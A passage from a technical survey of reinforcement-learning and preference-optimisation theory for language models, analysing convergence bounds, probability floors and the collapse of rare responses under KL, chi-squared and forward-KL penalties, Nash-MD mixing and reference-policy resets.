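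Progress here means reducing the policy's exploitability, the amount by which its regularised win rate against its worst opponent falls short of 1/2. The convergence theorem makes five assumptions:

- A1: moving the parameters by some distance changes the policy's probabilities by at most G times that distance, adding up the absolute changes. For softmax, G = 1.
- A2: the objective against any fixed opponent has curvature of at most L.
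- A3: the squared gradient is at least 2m times the exploitability, minus an error ε_PL, for every policy that the truncation step can produce.
- A4: the truncation step never raises exploitability.
- A5: the gradient estimate has a small bias, its noise has light tails, and its variance shrinks in proportion to the batch size.

A tabular softmax policy with truncation satisfies all five, with ε_PL = 0. The floor matters for A3 because m would otherwise have no positive lower bound.

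If βm is at least G² and the gradients are exact, each step of size 1/(2L) multiplies exploitability by at most 1 − m/(4L). With sampled gradients, exploitability falls in proportion to 1/t with high probability, down to a level set by the gradient bias. For a tabular policy, reaching an exploitability of ε takes about 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms and constants. With many prompts and under Fisher non-degeneracy, it takes about 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons, and the limits of the parameterisation leave some additional error.

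The proof for sampled gradients also needs batches that grow in proportion to t/m. On a fixed objective, a smaller step size is enough to suppress noise, because the error from noise scales with the square of the step size. In self-play, noise also changes the opponent, which adds an error term proportional to the step size. With a constant batch size, the bound would therefore level off above zero, however small the steps became.

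### Why a moving opponent requires βm ≥ G²

A gradient step improves the policy against its current opponent, but the opponent also changes during the step, which can undo some of the improvement. If g is the gradient and γ is the step size, the step gains γ‖g‖² to first order against the opponent as it was before the step.

The loss from the opponent's movement is at most half the product of two distances. The first is how far the policy moved, which A1 limits to Gγ‖g‖. The second is the distance between the policy and its best response, which Pinsker's inequality and the KL penalty limit to √(2E/β). A3 gives E ≤ ‖g‖²/(2m), so the loss is at most

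γ‖g‖² × G/(2√(βm)).

If βm = G², this bound is half the gain, so the policy still makes progress. If βm is below G²/4, it exceeds the gain, and the argument no longer guarantees progress.

For three equally likely reference actions, the paper's constants satisfy the condition only when β is at least about 13. The regularised equilibrium can change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is 1.08 at β = 13, so the theorem covers only games whose optimal policy is almost the same as the reference. The proof's schedule would also need about 140,000 comparisons for the first update alone.

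A better floor could not solve this, because at least one of the K actions has probability 1/K or less. That makes m at most β/K², so the condition can hold only if β is at least K.

It remains unclear whether such a condition is necessary for the algorithm to converge or only for the proof. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that a similar algorithm converges without it when the analysis can work directly with probabilities, where the problem is convex. They also report that exploitability can sometimes rise during training when β is small, and at one point they treat this as showing that the condition is necessary. That conclusion is too strong, because exploitability can rise temporarily even if the algorithm eventually converges.

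### The proximal-point version

The condition would be easier to satisfy with a heavier penalty, but a larger β would change the equilibrium. The proximal-point method makes the extra penalty temporary. In round k, it adds (β/η) times the KL divergence from the previous round's policy π_k, where η is a positive number that the trainer chooses. Self-play policy gradient solves this easier game approximately, and its solution becomes π_{k+1}. The total penalty weight during a round is

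β_total = β(1 + 1/η).

A small η can therefore satisfy the condition even when β is small. The equilibrium does not change, because the extra penalty is zero when the policy stays where it is. If each round solves its game exactly, the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium to the current policy shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + η/2 per round. Errors within the rounds add at most 2ε/β², where ε measures how accurately each round solves its game.

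The proximal method removes the lower limit on β, but its guarantee is still slow when some actions have very small probabilities. The stated complexity is again about 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons for a tabular policy, which doesn't show how much a small η slows convergence. Suppose that one of three equally likely actions always beats the other two, and β = 0.1. At equilibrium, the two losing actions each have a probability of about 0.007. As the policy approaches this equilibrium, the guaranteed floor for the temporary game also falls. With a uniform policy as the reference for the floor, the paper's constants require β_total to be about 446, so η is about 0.0002. The bound then needs about 41,000 rounds to cut the KL divergence by a factor of 100, and each round involves solving another game.

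### Nash Prox and its experiments

Nash Prox is the practical form of this method. It uses a squared loss like that of Online IPO, but measures log-ratios against a weighted combination of the fixed reference policy and a second copy of the model, called the target. After each update, the target's weights move a fraction κ of the way towards the trained model's weights, so about 1/κ updates correspond to one proximal round.

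Tiapkin and colleagues first tested the method on artificial preference games with random prompts and cyclic preferences. With κ shrinking during training, it reached lower average exploitability over 25 runs than Online IPO, two other methods for preference games, and Online DPO, which diverged.

They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, using a 2-billion-parameter judge for training and a separate 27-billion-parameter judge for the final comparison:

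| Comparison | Win rate of the first method |
|---|---|
| Nash Prox against the fine-tuned starting model | 94.3% |
| Nash Prox against Online IPO | 56.3% |
| Nash Prox against Online DPO | 53.4% |
| Online DPO against Online IPO | 52.8% |

The reported 99.9% confidence intervals extend at most 1.7 percentage points either side, so all four results are distinguishable from 50%. The advantage over Online IPO suggests that the extra penalty pulling towards a recent policy helps. Online DPO's win over Online IPO is harder to reconcile with the theory, because Online DPO is not designed to solve the preference game. The two other game-solving methods from the artificial test were left out because each configuration would have taken around 1,000 GPU-hours.

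The language model experiments do not test a probability floor, because Nash Prox does not truncate. They report win rates, which cannot be used to tell whether good responses became rare during training. The results support using a second, moving reference policy, but the convergence theorem applies to a different algorithm from Nash Prox.

### Floors in federated training

In federated training, a floor has to work for several agents at once. Each agent's objective satisfies a Łojasiewicz inequality, but Labbi and colleagues show that the average of these objectives may not. If the agents' environments differ, the best shared policy may have to be random, even though each agent alone has a deterministic optimal policy. Their proof therefore applies each agent's inequality separately and bounds how far the agents drift apart between rounds of averaging.

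The truncation threshold depends only on quantities that all the agents share, such as the number of actions and the discount factor, so the server can truncate once without lowering any agent's regularised objective.

With M agents and an entropy bonus, the method needs on the order of log(1/ε) rounds of communication and log(1/ε)/(Mε) samples to come within ε of the best regularised value. Without the bonus, it needs on the order of 1/ε rounds and 1/(Mε³) samples. Neither result guarantees an error below a level that depends on how much the agents' environments differ.

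These orders omit the factors that depend on the floor. The inequality for an agent with an entropy bonus contains the square of the smallest action probability. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 0.5, the federated threshold was about 10⁻¹⁷³³³, so its square is about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁶⁶. The bounds in the entropy-regularised actor-critic analysis have the same weakness wherever they depend on the floor.

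### Replacing softmax

Labbi and colleagues avoid the exponential by changing how the policy turns scores into probabilities. Softmax with a reference policy gives the probabilities that maximise the average score minus the KL divergence from the reference. Their f-SoftArgmax replaces KL in this maximisation with another divergence from a broad family, each defined by a function f. They use the same divergence as the penalty in the training objective.

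Computing the probabilities requires a number μ that makes them sum to one, which a program can find by repeated bisection. With softmax, an action whose score is x then has a probability ratio of exp(x − μ) to the reference. With the Tsallis divergence from the previous section, which corresponds to a parameter α of 1/2, the ratio is

1/(1 − (x − μ)/2)².

The table compares the two. Sensitivity is how fast the ratio changes with the score while μ stays fixed, and for softmax it equals the ratio itself.

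| Distance of score below μ | Softmax ratio and sensitivity | Tsallis ratio | Tsallis sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.028 | 0.0046 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00038 | 0.0000075 |

When scores are far below μ, the Tsallis policy responds to changes in them much more strongly than softmax does, because its probabilities fall far more slowly as scores drop. At a given ratio u below 1, it is less sensitive than softmax, with a sensitivity of u^1.5 rather than u. The theory excludes values of α above 1, which would have the opposite effect and give some actions a probability of exactly zero.

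With truncation, the expected shortfall after t steps is at most

(1 − αm/4)^t × D_0 + 6αs²/(Bm) + 6b²/m.

In this formula, α is the step size, B is the batch size, s² is the variance of a single-sample gradient estimate, b is its bias, and m is the uniform constant in the paper's inequality. Because the objective is fixed, the noise term shrinks with the step size, so batches do not have to grow as they do in self-play. But both error terms are divided by m, so a tiny floor reduces the final accuracy as well as the speed of convergence.

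Labbi and colleagues also bound the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best unregularised reward, which lets them compare divergences fairly. They reduce the penalty weight in proportion to ε, which makes the softmax bound exponential in 1/ε. The bound for Tsallis divergences is polynomial in 1/ε, and grows as ε⁻¹² with the best choice of the Tsallis parameter, ignoring logarithms.

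This is an enormous theoretical improvement, but the bound is still too large to be useful. With ε = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9, three equally likely reference actions and a smallest starting-state probability of 0.1, the softmax bound exceeds 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰ samples and the Tsallis bound with a parameter of 1/2 exceeds 10⁹⁰, ignoring unspecified constants. As in the three-action example, these are upper bounds, not predictions of how long training would take.

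Labbi and colleagues also added the new parameterisation and penalty to PPO and compared this variant with standard PPO on two control problems, with 25 runs per setting. They tuned the step size and penalty weight separately for each value of the Tsallis parameter. In a pole-balancing task, values below 1 gave a small advantage that grew as they added noise to the rewards. In an exploration task where only one sequence of moves reaches the main reward, a value of 0.7 did best on the largest grids. The results suggest that replacing softmax can help in practice, but the convergence theorem is about a different algorithm, and neither task involves preferences or language.

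## Do KL and entropy penalties keep probabilities away from zero?

KL and entropy penalties keep every probability in the optimal policy above zero. But when β is small, the lower limit is so close to zero that a rare response may never be sampled. A response can also become much rarer during training than it is under the optimal policy.

### The floor at the optimum

Recall that the KL-regularised optimum is

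π_β(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, so it cannot exceed exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward. It follows that

π_β(y)/π_ref(y) ≥ exp(−(r_max − r(y))/β).

If rewards span a range R, every response keeps at least exp(−R/β) of its reference probability. For R = 1, this minimum is about 37% at β = 1 and 0.0045% at β = 0.1.

If the reward is correct, the best response has the highest reward, so the optimum gives it at least its reference probability. If the trained policy gives it less, either training has not reached the optimum or the reward is wrong. For example, if a reward model scores the best response 0.5 below another response, the optimum at β = 0.1 could cut its probability to 0.7% of the reference value.

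Learned rewards often span a range much wider than 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that beats another 95% of the time has a reward about 3 higher. With R = 3 and β = 0.1, the guaranteed fraction is exp(−30), or about 10⁻¹³.

This analysis applies only at the optimum, and an earlier section showed that the best response can collapse during training despite a fixed KL penalty. Raheja and Pochhi also point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. On a finite dataset, even the optimum may have no floor. If y⁺ wins every recorded comparison with y⁻, the loss keeps falling as the implied reward gap grows, so R is effectively infinite and exp(−R/β) is zero.

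### What it costs to lose a rare action

Penalties differ in how strongly they resist an action's probability falling to zero. Suppose the reference policy gives an action a probability of 0.001, and training shifts that probability to the other actions in proportion to their probabilities. The table compares three penalties, each with a weight of 1. The chi-squared penalty is ½ Σ π_ref(a)(π(a)/π_ref(a) − 1)².

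| Penalty | Cost when the action falls to 0.000001 | Cost when it reaches zero | Upward push on its logit at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), the usual penalty | 0.00099 | 0.00100 | 0.0000069 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π), the forward KL penalty | 0.0059 | Infinite | 0.0010 |
| Chi-squared | 0.00050 | 0.00050 | 0.0000010 |

If the reference is uniform over 1,000 actions, an entropy bonus behaves as shown in the first row, and the log barrier, which rewards the average of log π(a) over all actions, behaves as shown in the second.

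Removing the action completely adds only 0.001 to the usual KL penalty, but the penalty's slope near zero keeps the action in the optimal policy. As the argument for truncation showed, the benefit per unit of probability restored grows without limit as an action's ratio to the reference approaches zero, so it eventually outweighs any finite difference in reward. The chi-squared penalty has a finite slope at zero, so its optimal policy can give an action zero probability. With two actions that are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0, this happens to the worse action whenever β is 0.5 or less.

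However, training adjusts logits, and the derivative with respect to a logit contains a factor of π(a), so the infinite slope has little effect, as the last column shows. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) applies both parts of this argument to an entropy bonus. Once an action's probability falls below an exponentially small threshold (exp(−1/β) for a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1), the bonus outweighs any possible disadvantage in reward. But the term π(a) log π(a) in the logit update goes to zero along with the probability.

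The guarantee is weaker when gradients are sampled. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) studies an entropy bonus with sampled gradients and growing batches. It proves that, with high probability, every action's probability stays above a chosen fraction of the smallest probability in the regularised optimum. However, training has to start so close to that optimum that the policy has already effectively solved the problem. For a single decision with rewards up to 1 and a chosen fraction of one half, the paper's measure of distance from the optimum must start below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ at β = 0.5, and below about 10⁻²² at β = 0.1.

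### Forward KL and the log barrier

Forward KL removes the factor of π(a). Its push on an action's logit is β(π_ref(a) − π(a)), which stays close to βπ_ref(a) however rare the action becomes. Adding the gradient of the average reward J gives, for the best action a*,

π(a*)(r(a*) − J − β) + βπ_ref(a*).

While J is more than β below the best reward, the first term is positive, so the total exceeds βπ_ref(a*). The best action may still lose probability for a while, but the gradient cannot get close to zero while the policy is far from optimal.

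This limits how long a plateau can last. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is at most 1, and exact gradient ascent starts at the reference policy with a step size of 1/3. The average reward is then more than β below the best for at most 6/(β²π_ref(a*)²) steps in total. With a reference probability of 1/6 and β = 0.01, this limit is about 2.2 million steps. Dividing β by 10 multiplies the limit by 100, whereas the delay under the usual KL penalty can grow exponentially as β shrinks.

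*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a similar result for the log barrier that also covers sequences of decisions. If the barrier's weight is small enough, any policy with a nearly zero gradient is close to optimal. Mei and colleagues note that this barrier penalises small probabilities more aggressively than an entropy bonus. They give its convergence rate as 1/√t and prove an exponential rate for the entropy bonus. The exponential rate depends on the smallest probability reached during training, so the entropy bonus is not faster in practice if a probability becomes tiny.

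*Score-Aware Policy-Gradient and Performance Guarantees using Local Lyapunov Stability* (2023) uses a forward KL penalty to keep the objective's maximum at finite parameters. When the best policy is deterministic, a softmax policy can approach it only by sending its parameters to infinity. The penalty prevents this for almost every choice of fixed reference policy, but it changes the original objective.

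For example, with three equally likely reference actions, rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and β = 0.1, the forward KL optimum gives each zero-reward action a probability of 0.032, compared with 0.000045 under the usual KL penalty. Forward KL would need a much smaller β to reach the same average reward.

For a language model, the forward KL penalty amounts to supervised training on responses sampled from the reference policy. If good responses have a total probability of 0.001 under the reference, about one in 1,000 of these samples will be good. This rate is low, but it does not fall as training changes the policy. The log barrier does not work for whole responses because it divides its weight equally among all possible token sequences, nearly all of which are gibberish.

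### Why chi-squared preference optimisation also needs KL

Chi-squared penalties strongly limit how fast a response's probability can grow but do little to stop it from vanishing. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use one to prevent overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in a learned reward and the policy's true quality falls. These errors are most likely on responses that were rare in the training data. The usual KL penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β).

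Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log u, with u = π(y)/π_ref(y), χPO uses

φ(u) = u + log u.

The u comes from the chi-squared penalty and the log u from the usual KL penalty. DPO's derivation requires an equation that recovers every response's reward from its probability ratio u. With chi-squared alone, all sufficiently bad responses can end up at probability zero. Their ratios are then all zero even if their rewards differ, so the rewards can't be recovered. The KL term keeps every ratio positive, so the equation holds for all responses.

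With both terms, the optimum satisfies, up to constant factors,

exp(−R/β) ≤ π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ 1 + R/β.

The lower limit is the same as with KL alone. The upper limit at R = 1 and β = 0.1 is 11, compared with about 22,000 for KL. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to a response with a reference probability of 0.001, and 0 to everything else. The KL optimum raises that response's probability to 0.96, but the χPO optimum raises it only to 0.009. The smaller increase is valuable if the score is a mistake, but it leaves the best response rare if the score is correct.

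χPO's guarantee depends on how well the reference policy covers a policy π*, measured by C, the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π*. With n preference pairs, and β chosen to suit π*, χPO's average reward falls short of that of π* by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n). Huang, Zhan and colleagues contrast this with DPO, which needs an amount of data that depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Their theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded implied rewards, and a model that can represent the regularised optimum. It also assumes that training finds the best fit to the data, so it does not address vanishing gradients.

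If a policy always gives the same response, C is one divided by that response's reference probability. Matching a response with a reference probability of 0.001 therefore takes about 100 times as much data as matching one at 0.1.

The guarantee is the same for any positive weight on the KL term up to one. Weighting the KL term by γ lowers the guaranteed floor to exp(−R/(γβ)), so the theorem does not rely on the floor being high enough to be useful. χPO also does little to soften the push against dispreferred responses that are already rare. The derivative of φ(u) with respect to log u is 1 + u, which is close to DPO's value of 1 when u is small. Clipping does limit the push, because a pair stops affecting training once the implied reward gap between its two responses exceeds twice the assumed maximum reward.

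Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that adding forward KL to DPO, as a supervised loss on reference samples, does not give a comparable guarantee against overoptimisation unless the set of possible policies is convex, which is unrealistic for language models. A penalty that protects rare actions may therefore do little about an unreliable reward, and vice versa.

### Preference collapse

Even a perfectly trained policy with an accurate reward can nearly erase a minority preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse. For two responses, the KL optimum satisfies

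π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Suppose the reference policy favours y₁ over y₂ by 99% to 1%, while people are evenly split between them. The two responses then have equal rewards, and the optimal policy stays at 99% to 1% for every β. If 70% of people prefer y₂ and β = 1, the optimal policy still gives y₁ a probability of about 98%. Replacing KL with another divergence of the same general type would not help in the evenly split case, because responses with equal rewards would still have the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability.

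A small β exaggerates preferences even when the reference is even:

| Share of people who prefer y₁ | Probability of y₁ at β = 1 | Probability of y₁ at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

Xiao and colleagues describe a reference model that favours one response 99 to 1 as the extreme case that can produce collapse. Their formula gives a response zero probability only if the reference does too, so "nearly erased" is more accurate than "collapsed". In pairs of responses they sampled from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference models usually gave almost all of the pair's probability to one response. They suspect this happens because the responses differ in length. If a typical token has a probability of 0.8, ten extra tokens make a response about one-ninth as likely. These imbalances are between particular wordings, so they may reveal little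 about the total probability of an opinion, which people can word in many ways.

Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match the population only where the answer is a matter of opinion. On a mathematics problem, the aim is to concentrate probability on the best answer.

To match the population, they look for a regulariser R(π) whose optimum is proportional to exp(r), the distribution that the Bradley–Terry rewards imply. Setting the derivative of Σ π(y)(r(y) + R(π(y))) to a constant and substituting r = log π + constant gives

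R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant.

The solution is R(π) = −log π, plus terms that do not affect the optimum. This is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and no reference policy.

Without a reference policy, only the reward model can mark gibberish as implausible, and its training data may not have included any. There are so many meaningless sequences that together they can take much of the probability. OPT-1.3B's perplexity on its own text (lower means more predictable) was about 2,344 with the matching regulariser and about 7 with the usual KL penalty. The proposed remedy is to apply the matching regulariser only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty elsewhere. This provably matches preferences among the responses above the threshold.

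With β = 1, the conditional version brought the model's preferences closer to the reward model's. The average KL divergence between their preferences over pairs of responses fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. However, the reported entropy on Llama-2-7B was lower than with the usual penalty (0.79 against 1.05), so the closer match does not show that the output became more varied. The average length also rose from 108 to 254. The best threshold was 0.3, far above the probability of almost any whole response, so the experiments presumably applied it to tokens, whereas the theorem concerns whole responses.

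Raheja and Pochhi later used the term "preference collapse" differently, applying it to maximising reward without any KL penalty, which puts all the probability on the top response. Xiao and colleagues also cover that case, but they mainly criticise the KL-penalised optimum.

### The geometric mixture in Nash-MD

Replacing the reward with a preference game can also preserve minority preferences. In the three-response cycle described earlier, Munos and colleagues make one group of people slightly smaller than the other two. The reward-maximising policy then switches entirely to one response, while the Nash policy moves only slightly away from one third each. This advantage depends on the cycle. With two responses and a 51% majority, the Nash policy without a KL penalty also chooses the majority's response every time.

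Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly mixes the current policy with the reference policy and then improves the result. The mixture is geometric, which means that it averages log probabilities:

π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−w) × π_ref(y)^w, with w = ηβ,

where η is the step size. The next policy is proportional to π_mix(y) × exp(η × the probability that y beats π_mix).

The geometric mixture multiplies a rare response's probability by a modest factor, but sets no minimum. An arithmetic mixture, (1 − w)π + wπ_ref, gives every response at least w times its reference probability. The table shows one mixing step with w = 0.05 for a rare action under a uniform reference over three actions, where the other two have probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1:

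| Probability before | After geometric mixing | After arithmetic mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.017 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.017 |
| 10⁻¹² | 3.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.017 |

Repeated geometric mixing does produce a floor if training starts at the reference policy and uses exact updates. Each step multiplies the differences between log-ratios by 1 − ηβ, then adds at most η. The differences therefore never exceed 1/β, and every response keeps at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. The floor shown in an earlier section for exact gradient ascent on fixed rewards was lower, at exp(−2/β).

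Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the KL divergence from the regularised Nash policy to the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This direction of KL penalises the current policy for giving a response too little probability, but it weights each penalty by the response's probability under the Nash policy. If that probability is 0.001 and β = 0.1, the bound guarantees the response at least a tenth of that probability under the current policy only after about 570,000 steps.

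These guarantees require the win probability of every possible response. In the version for language models, the trained policy generates one response and the mixture generates the opposing one. The update changes the log probability of the policy's response only, so if the mixture produces a rare good answer, the update does not directly reinforce it, even if it wins the comparison.

The mixture may still improve training in other ways. In the summarisation experiments by Munos and colleagues, a policy trained against a mixture with w = 0.125 beat one trained against itself in 59% of comparisons, as judged by a language model. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, extended the method to conversations and found a similar advantage, with the mixture winning 56% of comparisons. They conjecture that a policy trained against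 itself can become nearly deterministic, which makes its two conversations too similar for a useful comparison, and that the mixture adds variety.

Computing the geometric mixture exactly would require normalising over all possible responses, so Munos and colleagues approximate it by interpolating between the two models' logits. An arithmetic mixture doesn't need this normalisation. But if only the opponent uses the arithmetic mixture, the floor applies only to the opponent's probabilities, and the trained policy's probabilities can still collapse.

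## Does resetting the reference policy prevent collapse?

Resetting the reference policy to the latest trained policy can prevent coverage collapse if the reward is correct and training solves each round accurately. With resets, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not over the whole run.

### The dilemma of a fixed reference

With a fixed reference, a weak KL penalty lets the probability of the best response collapse, and a strong one keeps the policy from improving much. Huang and colleagues illustrate both cases on a problem with one prompt and 102 responses. The base model assigns probability 1/16 to the best response, which has reward 1, and 1/3 to a response with reward 0.8. The other 100 responses have reward 0 and share the remaining probability, so the average reward starts at 0.33.

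Reaching an average reward of 0.99 with a small safety margin requires β to be at most about 0.042. With that penalty, exact gradient ascent needed 7,364 steps, most of them on a plateau where the best response was very rare. At β = 1.28, the penalty keeps the policy near the base model, but even the optimal policy then has an average reward of only 0.47.

At β = 1.28, training reached 0.99 in 2,911 steps when the reference policy was reset every 100 steps, and in 520 steps when it was reset every 10. These speed-ups of 2.5 and 14 times are useful, but far from exponential.

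### Approximate Policy Mirror Descent

Huang and colleagues call their general method Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, or APMD. It starts from the base model and repeats two steps:

1. Set the reference policy to the latest policy, π_t.
2. Train the next policy, π_{t+1}, to approximately maximise average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_t).

If training solved every round exactly, the formula for the KL-regularised optimum would give

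π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z_t,

where Z_t is the average of exp(r/β) under π_t. Applying this t times multiplies the exponentials together:

π_t(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(t r(y)/β).

An optimal response can never lose probability on this path. Each round multiplies its probability by exp(r_max/β)/Z_t. Since Z_t is an average of exp(r/β), it cannot exceed exp(r_max/β), so the factor is at least 1. An exact round adds r/β to each response's logit regardless of its probability, as natural policy gradient does with exact rewards, so the logit of a common second-best response cannot grow faster than that of a rare best response.

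The table applies this to the earlier three-response example, with β = 1:

| Round | Best (reward 1) | Runner-up (reward 0.9) | Bad (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.860 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.923 | 0.021 | 0.887 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.928 | 0.009 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.869 | 0.000006 | 0.913 |
| 30 | 0.527 | 0.473 | almost 0 | 0.953 |
| 50 | 0.892 | 0.108 | almost 0 | 0.989 |

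With a fixed reference and the same β, the policy would stay where it was after round 1. The policy after round 50 is also the optimum for a fixed reference with β = 1/50. Resets therefore lead to the same policies as a weaker penalty, but the best response never becomes rare along the way.

The path also gives a rate of convergence. Let p_t be the total probability of the optimal responses after t rounds. Huang and colleagues show that

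r_max − J(π_{t+1}) ≤ β log(p_{t+1}/p_t).

If the average reward after a round is still far below the best, that round must have raised the optimal responses' probability by a large factor, because the shortfall is at most β times the log of that factor. When we add these bounds over all rounds, the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the shortfalls total at most β log(1/p_0), where p_0 is the optimal responses' starting probability. The average reward never falls, so the shortfall after t rounds is at most β log(1/p_0)/t. Starting from a probability of 0.0001 instead of 1/6 therefore requires only about five times as many rounds for the same bound, although each round may take far more gradient steps. With many prompts, the logarithm of the base model's response coverage replaces log(1/p_0).

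### Resetting too soon

Resetting the reference policy after every gradient step does not prevent collapse. When the policy equals its reference, the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the first step of each round is an ordinary gradient step on reward. With one exact step per round, APMD is the same as unregularised gradient ascent and has the same coverage collapse.

In the three-response example with a step size of 1, the best response's probability falls from 0.050 to about 0.047 over the first seven steps. By then the runner-up is more probable than under the reference, and the penalty starts to limit its growth. The best response returns to 0.050 after just over 20 steps and then approaches 0.057. With a reset every five steps, the best response would be less probable at the start of the second round than at the start of the first.

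Solving each round completely also wastes steps. In the problem with 102 responses, the exact path reaches an average reward of 0.99 in its 30th round. The run with 100 steps per round also reached 0.99 in its 30th round, after 2,911 steps in total, so it was following the path closely. The run with 10 steps per round needed 52 rounds but only about 520 steps. This was the fastest of the five settings tried, which ranged from 1 to 100 steps per round.

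Huang and colleagues note that, in practice, the inner loop often runs for only one to four gradient steps. They recommend solving each round accurately enough to keep errors from compounding.

### How much error each round can have

Theorem 3.1 sets out how accurate each round has to be. Write C for the base model's response coverage, T for the number of rounds and π*_t for the exact solution of round t. The theorem requires every round to satisfy

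KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π*_t) ≤ 1/(64 C T² log(eT)).

The final policy's average reward is then within β log(2C)/T of the best. For at least a fraction 1 − 1/(2√log(eT)) of prompts, weighted by frequency, the total probability of the optimal responses also stays at or above half its base-model value in every round.

In the three-response example, C is 20. For 50 rounds at β = 1, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.074, compared with 0.011 on the exact path. The allowed error per round is only about 6 × 10⁻⁸, because this direction of KL increases very little when the policy loses a rare response.

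An error of size e can lower a probability p by a fraction of roughly √(2e/p). At the allowed error, the best response can lose about 0.16% of its probability per round, or 8% over 50 rounds. The allowed error shrinks in proportion to 1/C because optimal responses may be rare, and to 1/T² because the losses add up across rounds.

The guarantee for "most" prompts is fairly weak. It covers 77% of prompts for 50 rounds and 82% for 1,000, and covering 90% would take more than 10 billion rounds. If a problem has only one prompt, the guarantee always holds. The theorem also preserves only the probability that the base model already assigns. If the base model gives an optimal response a probability of one in a billion, keeping half of that is of little use.

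### PPO-NoClip

A trainer can't directly set the policy to the exact solution of a round, so Huang and colleagues also analyse algorithms that approximate it from samples. The first, PPO-NoClip, resembles PPO without its clipping rule. In each round it draws N responses from π_t and reuses them for K gradient steps on the regularised objective. It weights each response by π(y)/π_t(y) because the policy being trained, π, has moved away from π_t, which generated the responses.

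Their analysis uses softmax-linear policies (softmax with the linear function approximation described earlier), with d features for each response. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the weight vector that gives the rewards. With β = B, PPO-NoClip comes within ε of the best average reward with probability at least 1 − δ, using

- about C B³/ε³ gradient steps and
- about C B³ (d + log(1/δ))/ε³ sampled responses,

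ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving ε multiplies both by eight.

The proof depends on keeping two ratios under control for every response throughout a round:

π(y)/π_t(y) ≤ exp(8B/β) and π*_t(y)/π(y) ≤ exp(4B/β).

The first ratio is the importance weight, and a large value would make the gradient estimate noisy. The second is large when the policy gives too little probability to a response that the round's solution favours. The gradient could then nearly vanish while the policy is still far from that solution, as in the Łojasiewicz inequality for unregularised training.

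At β = B, the limits are about 2,981 and 55, so no response falls below 1/55 of its target probability in that round. Raising β to 8B would lower the limits to 2.7 and 1.6, but training would need eight times as many rounds.

The benefit comes from staying near the reference policy, not from reusing data. A variant that draws fresh responses at every gradient step has no importance weights, but its analysis still requires the strong penalty for moving away from π_t.

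On the hard problem from Theorem 2.1, a fixed reference requires a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε, whereas PPO-NoClip requires about 1/ε³. Because of its constants, the full proof establishes this advantage only at accuracies that few training runs would need. With a step size of 1/5, the lower bound for a fixed reference exceeds 1/ε³ only when ε is below about 0.00008, and PPO-NoClip's unstated constants could lower that threshold further.

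### Fitting log-ratios to rewards

Other algorithms turn each round into a regression problem. Taking logarithms of the exact solution gives

β log(π*_t(y)/π_t(y)) = r(y) − b_t, where b_t = β log Z_t.

A trainer can sample responses from π_t and minimise the squared difference between the two sides. The objective has no separate KL penalty, but the ratio to π_t has a similar effect. It also has an advantage over policy gradient for rare responses. In a tabular policy, the expected gradient for a response is proportional to its probability under π_t, which stays fixed during the round, rather than to its current probability.

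The difficulty is that b_t is an average over all responses. Kimi K1.5 and K2, two language models trained with this kind of loss, replaced it with simpler estimates. Huang and colleagues analyse two versions, along with an on-policy version of REBEL, a 2024 method that compares pairs of responses:

| Method | Treatment of b_t | β as ε shrinks | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
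| KimiPO | Replaced by the mean reward | Grows as 1/√ε | 1/ε^3.5 | 1/ε^3.5 |
| KimiPO-Norm | Estimated from about 1/ε extra responses per prompt | Constant | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | Cancels between two responses | Constant | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |

The last two columns omit constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. The mean reward is always at most b_t, and the gap shrinks as β grows. At the start of the three-response example, the gap is 0.015 at β = 1 and 0.002 at β = 10. KimiPO therefore needs a heavier penalty than the others, and more rounds to compensate.

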